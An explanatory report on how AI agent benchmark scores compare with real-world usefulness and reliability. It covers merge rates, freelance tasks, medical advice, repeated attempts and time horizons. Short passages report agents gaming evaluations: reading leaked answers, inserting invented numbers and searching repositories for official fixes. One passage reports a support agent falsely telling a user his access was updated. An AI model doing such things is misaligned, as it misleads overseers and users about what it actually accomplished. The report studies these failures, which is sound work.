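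For every task, a file on the agent's computer contained both the question and the correct answer. The software passed only the question to the agent, but the agent could open the file and read the answer. Princeton removed the answers from these files.

Many tasks also had attachments whose file paths included the name "gaia-benchmark". The agent could tell from the name which test it was taking and therefore what to search for, although the name did not reveal any answers. The researchers removed the name from the paths.

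Copies of the benchmark, including the answers, were also easy to find on the web. The researchers couldn't disconnect the agent from the web because many GAIA tasks require browsing. They found many cases in which the agent had gone straight to a known copy to look up the answer, so they blocked the common sites that host copies. For Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Anthropic blocked more than 40 web addresses and search patterns, including a discussion thread and several news articles.

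The Princeton audit also found faults that had made the agent fail. A missing piece of software caused it to fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, and it could read certain files but not write them. The old scores therefore included failures caused by these faults as well as successes the agent had not earned.

Undetected cheating counts as success on any kind of task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent that was supposed to reproduce a scientific paper's results by running its code. When the code produced errors, the agent edited the file and inserted invented numbers. Coding agents can also cheat by looking for the official fix in a project's saved history. A talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried this in 25% of the attempts examined and Opus 4.7 in 18%, compared with about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. The summary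 did not report how many of these searches succeeded.

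## How do scores compare with results in real use?

A coding agent might solve 60% of a benchmark's problems but produce a usable repair for only 30% of a company's bugs. This gap could arise because the company's bugs differ from the benchmark's, because its engineers reject repairs that automatic tests would accept, or because the people using the agent describe a bug badly or misunderstand the answer. A study can isolate one of these reasons only if it holds the other two constant, but most comparisons change at least two at once.

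### Changing the tasks but not the grader

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small trial that changed mainly the tasks. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 jobs from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each job, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR graded the agent's code with the developers' tests, which the agent could not see. The code passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points.

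The same model had about a 50% chance of success on METR's benchmark tasks that took a person about an hour. The real jobs were slightly longer and the margin of error was wide, so the two results agree about as closely as a trial of this size could show.

Some features of the jobs probably helped the benchmark predict the result. METR chose only jobs that came with tests and prepared a working environment for each. Both projects document their code well and hold their discussions in public, so the agent could read whatever a human developer would have read.

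### When maintainers review the code

METR's staff then read the agent's code for 15 of the jobs and found that none of the patches, or proposed changes, was ready to merge into the project. Four had passed the automatic tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. One of the four did not perform its main function correctly, although it had passed.

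Four patches is a very small sample. Even if 40% of patches that passed the tests were ready to merge, there would be a 13% chance that none of the four were. METR also judged the patches itself, without asking the projects' maintainers, who decide what gets merged.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review.) The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

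Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged every one of these patches years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 points below the automatic test score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that an average model in the study passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, and that maintainers would have merged its patch for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

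The maintainers reviewed the same patches that had been tested, so a difference in tasks cannot explain the gap. They were stricter than the tests. They rejected some patches for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, which may matter little to someone who only wants the bug fixed. They also rejected patches that broke something else or did not fix the bug, which would matter to any user.

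The size of the gap is less certain. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. But the maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches, which would have raised the 68% and made the adjusted gap too large. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automatic tests. In a small check, it found a valid patch among the failures for only one of 27 problems. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more tests that only one way of writing a repair could pass, so the maintainers might have accepted more of the failed patches than METR assumed.

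The gap also varied between projects. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between their gaps could come from the projects or from the two reviewers.

A stricter judge has an even larger effect on time horizons. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon at about 50 minutes using the automatic tests, but about 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. A model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the rate at every length greatly shortens the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR cautions that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's problems cover a narrow range of lengths.

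It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but this result depended on which models METR included. Newer models may also write code that maintainers like better. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses different tasks and a different judge. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs launched it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents can complete paid freelance projects. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. The freelancers supplied the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. Half the projects had taken them more than 11.5 hours.

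In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. In another, the agent had to turn a scanned plan and some site photographs into a floor plan and realistic pictures of a new bathroom. Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well.

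At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In the latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Import AI (2026) reported a top score of 16.1% in July, but that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The leaderboard does not yet include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

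Some of the improvement came from a better setup. The most an agent could spend on each project rose from $30 at launch to $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two new models. The newer agents could also operate desktop programs with a mouse and keyboard, and a separate critic agent reviewed each draft and sent it back for changes. Customers could use the same setup, so the scores are fair, but they do not show how much the models alone improved.

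Fable 5 also scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses automatic tests to grade solutions to programming problems. In the benchmark with the 15.8% score, people judge animations, floor plans and many other kinds of work. Because both the tasks and the grading differ, we can't tell how much each contributes to the gap.

### Replacing the human judges with an AI

For the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety isolated the effect of the judge. It built an AI judge that opened the agent's work and the professional's and decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The researchers adjusted the judge until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models roughly matched the human judges' 3.3%. Then they applied it to two models that had not been used to adjust it.

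| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it more than doubled both scores. Even if it accepted everything that the people accepted, they had rejected about 65% of the GPT-5.5 work that it passed. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that did not match its crude 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice the mismatch.

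These figures also show that a verifier for this kind of work would be hard to build. The AI judge must have accepted at least 11% to 12% of the unacceptable work. By the formula for retrying until acceptance, its approval could multiply the odds that a piece of work is good by no more than 8 or 9, compared with 20 for the verifier that wrongly accepts 5%. The judge could also compare the work with a professional's version, which a deployed system would not have. Because it matched people on the earlier models but failed on the newer ones, a company would need to recheck its verifier whenever it changed models.

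### What the freelance scores leave out

The researchers selected these real projects from an initial 550, removing those that were incomplete, hard to reproduce or not of professional quality. They also excluded physical work, projects such as search engine optimization whose results take a long time to appear, and anything that required dealing directly with a client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the remaining tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score would not mean AI could do the whole job.

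In other ways the index may be too demanding. A client with little money might accept work slightly worse than a professional's. A second freelancer would sometimes fall short of the first, just as METR's maintainers rejected some human patches. Without a score for a second freelancer, we do not know how far below 100% a competent person would score.

Scores also depend on how much of a task a model must get right to pass. Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase gives models long office projects with thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and other files, and grades the results against lists of criteria. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. The stronger models tended to satisfy the obvious requirements but miss details that they could have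 found only by combining several files, and a reviewer could easily miss those details too.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). This is the share of criteria met, not the share of jobs completed. In an earlier trial, AI failed every task that an Epoch researcher took from his own job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, even though two of them lead Epoch's index of general AI capability.

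### When a patient uses the model

In all these studies, the model received the task directly. Many systems instead depend on a person to explain the problem and act on the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much can go wrong at those two steps.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient, list the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

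The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models. Separately, they had a language model play the patient and consult each one. They used the same answer key throughout, for which three doctors had agreed on the best course of action in each scenario and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
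|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient consulting a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person consulting a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Giving people a model that could name a relevant condition 95% of the time did not help them on these scenarios. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

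Depending on the model, the AI mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below the 95% it reached when tested alone. One reason is that people left out symptoms. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later.

The larger loss came after the model had answered. In roughly half or more of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the person's final answer included no relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% were correct. Of the conditions people listed, 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better at picking the right suggestion than chance.

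The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

This study comes closest to isolating the effect of human users, because the models, scenarios and answer key stayed the same. Part of the drop may still come from the format, since a model working alone got a complete description written by doctors, while a model in a conversation had to find out what was wrong. Simulated patients also named a relevant condition much less often than the models did alone, which suggests that the format matters.

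But simulated patients were a poor substitute for real people. The two groups named the right conditions in different scenarios. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never, while people's choices varied much more. This is a reason for caution about simulated customers like those in τ-bench. Exam questions were no better a guide to how people would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

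The participants were not really ill. Someone in pain might describe symptoms more carefully, or might panic and leave more out. The models also date from 2024. Newer models know more medicine, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether that will help their users. A model that asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation might help more.

### When a developer uses the model

In another trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools. At the time, the leading models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The trial and the benchmark differed in their tasks, their standard for finished work and the role of the developer, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause. METR thinks the gap between automatic tests and maintainers' standards may explain part of the slowdown.

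A patch that fails review can still be useful. In its trial of 15 patches, METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make a patch ready to merge, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. The original jobs had taken an average of 1.3 hours. These estimates cover only the repair, so a developer who also spent half an hour instructing the agent and checking its work would save little or no time.

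Feedback could also raise the merge rate. The models in METR's maintainer study had one attempt and never saw the reviewers' comments, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a review. METR expects that better instructions or feedback would fix many of the problems the maintainers found. A company that gives its agent review comments might merge far more than 23% of the agent's patches, but its engineers would have to review some of them twice.

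## How often do current agents repeat a success?

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had 18 models attempt each of 507 office tasks 20 times. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had a single-attempt success rate of 66.5% but completed only 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts.

The Thinkingbox benchmark simulates support desks at five invented companies: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, a digital bank and a consulting firm. As in τ-bench, the agent follows a written policy, talks to a simulated customer or employee, and passes only if the company's records end up in the one correct state, with no missing, wrong or extra changes. A language model also checks the agent's last message on 30 of the 507 tasks. On the other 477, an agent that makes the right changes still passes if it describes them wrongly.

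In one task, Daniel Wright, a newly promoted bank employee, asks for permission to edit records in a program where he has read-only access. In one failed attempt, the agent confirmed his new role and tried to grant the permission, but the system returned an error because Wright already had some access. The agent should have removed the old permission, granted the new one and filed a support ticket. Instead, it told Wright that it had updated his access.

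Users may not notice failures like this. Across 12 of the models, 81% of failed attempts ended normally after the agent had changed the records. In two thirds of all failures, the last tool call also returned no explicit error.

### Always, sometimes or never

The table divides the 507 tasks according to how often each model solved them.

| Model | Single-attempt success rate | Solved all 20 times | Solved sometimes | Never solved | Published pass^20 |
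|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 31.6% | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 65.9% | 8.9% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 70.6% | 13.2% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 20.1% | 68.4% | 11.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 25.4% | 29.0% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 80.5% | 6.1% | 17.6% |

Li and colleagues use the plug-in estimate of pass^20, which gives a task partial credit for 19 successes in 20 attempts, so most of their figures are higher than the share of tasks solved every time. For Opus 5 the two are identical, so its published figure is probably just that share.

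Opus 5 and Astra are closest to the all-or-nothing agent, while Kimi-K3 gets mixed results on four tasks out of five. Of the tasks it solved at least once, Astra solved 64% every time. The figure was 60% for Opus 5, 28% for GPT-5.4 and 14% for Kimi-K3.

Twenty successes in a row is a strict standard, and a user may care more about whether the next attempt will succeed. The counts are enough to calculate a minimum probability of that after one success. If an attempt by Opus 5 or Astra succeeds, another attempt at the same task will succeed at least 88% of the time. The minimum is about 75% for GPT-5.4 and 63% for Kimi-K3. The true rates are higher because some of the mixed tasks are surely harder for the model than others.

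Astra also repeats its failures. It never solved 147 of the tasks, but most of these are possible, since GPT-5.4 solved at least 102 of them at least once. Astra may be making the same mistake each time or reading the policy in a way that the answer key rejects. A company could find many of these tasks in a short trial and send them to a person. Kimi-K3, by contrast, solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, so it would gain most from retries if the company had a good verifier and could undo the failed attempts.

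### Newer models at similar accuracy

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same single-attempt success rate, but Opus 5 solved nearly twice as many tasks on all 20 attempts. Astra's single-attempt rate was 7 points lower than GPT-5.4's, yet it solved 231 tasks on all 20 attempts, while GPT-5.4 solved 128. Astra also solved more than twice as many tasks on all 20 attempts as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had about the same single-attempt rate as Astra.

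Other recent models did not improve in this way. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.4 but was less accurate, and there were fewer tasks that it solved on every attempt. Kimi-K3 is also newer and had the lowest share of the six models. A later release date is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will repeat its successes, even among models from the same company.

The simulated customer may account for part of the difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. Its first message is fixed, but its later wording varies between attempts, and it sometimes invents facts. Two language models checked a sample of its replies for unsupported or contradictory statements. They flagged 10.4% of its replies to GPT-5.4 and 1.7% of its replies to Opus 5. In a smaller sample covering many models, human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags.

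Even a rare simulator fault can affect many tasks when each is attempted 20 times. GPT-5.4 received 512 of these replies in 1,000 sampled attempts, so perhaps 26 contained a real invention. If each invention ruined a different attempt, and they were spread evenly across the tasks, they would cause 2.6% of attempts to fail, and a task would have a 41% chance of at least one such failure in 20 attempts. It is extreme to assume that every invention ruins an attempt, since many would do no harm, but the simulator could still explain a good part of the gap.

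Technical errors have a similar effect because Li and colleagues count them as failures. If 1% of attempts ended in a server error, an otherwise perfect agent would complete a task 20 times in a row only 82% of the time. Those errors would affect customers too, but the model doesn't cause them.

### A score for consistency

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 165 tasks of GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the developer allowed it. They calculated 12 measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules, and how badly).

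Their main measure of consistency starts from p, the share of the five attempts that succeeded. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five attempts agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the formula measures only whether the results agree. This is deliberate, since such failures are predictable, but it means readers also need the agent's accuracy to interpret the score. On Princeton's leaderboard, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds 16.7% of the time but has the fifth-highest consistency score, 0.80.

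The formula in the preprint mistakenly used an estimate of variance meant for inferring a wider population from a small sample. For five attempts, this estimate is 25% larger than the observed variance. As a result, any task with mixed results got a negative score, which the software raised to zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. Four readers independently found the mistake, and the team corrected it.

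*New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the preprint, gave consistency scores from 30% to 75%. The corrected leaderboard runs from 0.55 to 0.87. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the team also added newer models and closed the leaks in GAIA. Measuring only five attempts also makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt ought to score 0 but will average 0.2, because luck moves its share of successes away from one half, and the formula counts that deviation as consistency. With 20 attempts, the average would be 0.05.

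Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. The amount of computing they used also varied widely between attempts at the same task, especially on GAIA, so the cost of a job was hard to predict. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Some agents became more consistent on harder tasks because they nearly always failed them.

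### Rephrased requests and self-assessment

Real customers won't repeat a request word for word. The Princeton researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording. This ratio ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 on the leaderboard. The most accurate agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and has a ratio of 0.90, so rewording the requests would lower its success rate to about 72%.

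The agents coped better with technical faults than with rephrased instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools return errors or time out with 20% probability, most agents lost little or no accuracy. Changes such as a different date format also had small effects. Rephrasing hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that an airline's tools limit what an agent can do after misreading a request, whereas an agent searching the web may go in a completely different direction.

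After each task, the team also asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. They tested these ratings for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is whether the ratings are right on average, so that an agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination is whether the agent gives higher ratings to its successes than to its failures. It is scored as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings would score 0.5.

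Calibration has improved a good deal in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination has not improved in the same way, and on GAIA it got worse in some of the newest models. The leaderboard scores for discrimination range from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent has the lowest score, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying its wrong answers. On the airline tasks, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their accuracy even modestly by setting aside the tasks they were least sure of.

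A language model reviewed the conversations from the airline tasks and found far fewer rule violations by recent models than by earlier ones. Most of the recent violations were minor, and wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind.

### Is reliability lagging behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

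Across the 15 agents on Princeton's leaderboard, the reliability score correlates strongly with accuracy (0.92). The least accurate agent has a reliability score of 0.69, while the leader, with an accuracy of 74.6%, has 0.87. This could suggest that more capable agents are simply more reliable, and that the separate score adds little.

Most of the rise comes from predictability. Between those two agents, consistency goes from 0.72 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94, but predictability goes from 0.43 to 0.84. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's stated confidence and its result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If an agent reported 90% confidence after every task and its accuracy rose from 16.7% to 74.6%, its predictability score would rise from 0.32 to 0.79, even though it would be no better at telling its successes from its failures.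 The score therefore depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it, and predictability is the main source of the correlation.

Consistency scores also need adjusting, because the formula gives high scores to agents that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. One way is to compare each agent with two imaginary agents of the same accuracy: one with the same chance of success on every task, and an all-or-nothing agent that either always passes or always fails a given task. At 79% accuracy, the first would average 0.47 over five attempts and the second would score 1. The real agent with that accuracy scores 0.87, about three quarters of the way from the first to the second. By this measure, the four most accurate agents are 64% to 76% of the way to all-or-nothing, and the other 11 are 44% to 66% of the way. The calculation is rough because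 the leaderboard combines two benchmarks, but it supports the claim of a real and modest improvement.

Whether that counts as lagging depends partly on the units. There is no standard for how many points of accuracy should match a 0.1 gain in consistency, and robustness was already so high that it had little room to rise. The clearest evidence for a lag comes from the newest models the team tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

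The researchers answer two objections. The first is that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. They accept this for an agent that never fails, but current agents are far from that, and developers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Two agents with the same imperfect score can fail in very different ways, as Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 do in Li and colleagues' results.

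The second objection is that people do not always want consistency. Someone using a model to think of ideas would be annoyed to get the same list every time, and an agent that always follows one route may be easier to audit but worse at adapting. The researchers reply that users can drop or reweight any measure that does not suit their purpose. This is reasonable, but it makes a single overall reliability score less useful, since two buyers could rank the same agents differently.

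In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues also list reasons they might be wrong. They chose their measures before running the experiments, but the choice was still subjective. Reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, but that might still be fast enough. If the trend in their data continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. The researchers doubt the trend will continue that way, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

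The Thinkingbox results are the best evidence against the Princeton team's description of reliability as an industry-wide plateau. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which the team did not test, repeat their successes far more often than earlier models of similar accuracy. But these are two models on one benchmark, and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-K3 fit the Princeton account. So reliability did improve slowly until about mid-2026, and at least two models have since done much better.

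### Coding and desktop work

Agents also fail to repeat their successes on work other than fixing bugs. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 284 tasks that involved answering questions about a large program, writing tests or reorganizing code without changing what it does. Each agent made three attempts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also used three attempts for most of their experiments on OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop computer tasks.

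Dividing the share of tasks an agent solves in all three attempts by its single-attempt success rate gives the share of successes that would be followed by two more.

| Agent | Benchmark | Single-attempt success rate | Solved all three times | Successes followed by two more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | SWE Atlas | 43.5% | 29.2% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | SWE Atlas | 41.9% | 29.2% | 70% |
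| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | SWE Atlas | 31.6% | 14.4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | OSWorld | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% |
| Kimi 2.5 | OSWorld | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its successes far more often on desktop tasks than on code. Repeatability therefore depends on the kind of work as well as the model, so a buyer can't assume that a figure measured on one kind of work applies to another.

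The coding results also support the Princeton finding of slow progress. Claude Opus 4.7 was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.6, but the share of successes followed by two more rose only from 66% to 70%. From GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4, accuracy rose by 6 points and this share rose from 65% to 67%.

Some of the variation in SWE Atlas may come from the grader. A language model checks each answer against a list of requirements, and in the question-answering tasks the agent fails if it misses any of them. When Raghavendra and colleagues had the model grade 30 answers five times each, its judgment varied on only about four of the 510 requirements. But a different judgment on one requirement can turn a pass into a failure, so up to about four of the 30 results could have changed.

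### What makes results more repeatable

Removing randomness from the model gave mixed results. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three small open models at temperature 0 and used calculations that do not depend on server load, a method Thinking Machines had tested. Two of the models solved more tasks on all three attempts. For the third, a Qwen model, the share of tasks solved on all three attempts fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. All three models still succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others, because a desktop does not behave identically each time even if the model does.

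Cosmetic changes to the desktop can make an agent less likely to repeat a success. When the researchers made changes that had no bearing on the task, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved all three times fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi 2.5's barely changed.

Clearer instructions helped more. With instructions rewritten to spell out the grader's criteria, GPT-5 solved 57.6% of the tasks all three times, up from 45.4%. Claude rose from 61.2% to 67.3% and Kimi from 35.7% to 38.2%. GPT-5 and Claude became more consistent as well as more accurate, since the share of their successes followed by two more rose to 85% and 92%. Kimi's share did not rise. An agent that gets a vague request may interpret it differently each time, and only some interpretations will match what the user wanted. But the researchers took the missing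 details from the grading code, and in real work somebody would have to supply them or the agent would have to ask.

In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent could explore different approaches during development and then keep to one plan once it is in use. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested a similar idea by running the small models at temperature 0 again, but having each one write a plan before starting and reuse it on every attempt. Compared with temperature 0 alone, the plan raised the Qwen model from 16.6% to 21.9%, about where it had been before the researchers removed the randomness. It lowered another model from 20.5% to 16.9% and barely changed the third.

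In another version, the agents first attempted each task several times with the clearer instructions. A model then compared the successful and failed attempts and wrote a plan for the next ones. After two rounds, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved all three times had risen from 57.6% to 65.1%, and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round, then recovered to 66.2%. The researchers suspect that Claude, which tends to solve tasks by writing code, was making changes that were not visible to the comparing model. The method also needs somebody to label each earlier attempt as a success or a failure, so it could be practical for a report that a company runs every week but not for a one-off request.

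A better harness can raise accuracy without making successes much more repeatable. GPT-5.4 solved 38.0% of the SWE Atlas tasks per attempt in a minimal harness and 43.5% in OpenAI's own Codex, where it explored and ran the code more. But the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose only from 28.9% to 29.2%. Almost all the extra successes were on tasks it still sometimes failed.

Training may help more. Li and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, using the Thinkingbox grader to reward attempts that left the records correct, and its single-attempt success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Their table of repeated attempts covers only the untrained version, which solved 7.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts.

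## How do errors add up over a long task?

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, because 0.95²⁰ is 0.36. At 99.9% per step, it will do so 98% of the time. Over 100 steps, the success rate is 0.6% for the first agent and 90% for the second.

This arithmetic assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never repairs a mistake. If an agent instead misunderstands 5% of its jobs, gets every step of those wrong and does everything else perfectly, each step still succeeds 95% of the time, and the agent completes 95% of its jobs. If each of the 20 steps failed on a different 5% of jobs, every job would fail. Repairs also raise the success rate. If steps fail independently, an agent that errs on 5% of them but fixes nine out of ten of its errors would finish about 90% of 20-step jobs.

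Under the two assumptions, an agent with per-step accuracy p can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a success rate of s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that single-step tests can hide progress. Raising per-step accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, from 99% to 99.9%, extends the task an agent can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693.

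### From steps to hours

Most jobs don't come with a count of steps, so METR's time horizons use human working time instead. On the curve that METR fits to each agent's results, the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the time horizon at any success rate p, as METR explains in a note from March 2026:

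h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler model. The agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the simple product again, with minutes instead of steps, and the horizon is

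h ln(p) / ln(0.5)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. METR's curve passes through both points if b is 2/3. Ord's model has only one adjustable number, so its values in the table come from fitting it to the 50% point alone.

| Required success rate | METR's curve | Ord's model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 30 minutes | 77 minutes |
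| 95% | 2.9 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 15 seconds | 3.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.5 seconds | 21 seconds |

The example is close to a real case. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be about 7 seconds on METR's curve and about 4 minutes on Ord's.

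Ord's model clearly doesn't fit the 80% point, but that doesn't make METR's curve trustworthy at 99%. Its estimate there is half a second, which is too short for a person even to read a task. Both 99% figures come from extending a curve far beyond the success rates that the data can estimate reliably.

The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them, and METR's note shows that a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. But its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only add successes.

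The curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption for 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. In the worked example, that whole range lies between the 99% horizon and the 80% horizon.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

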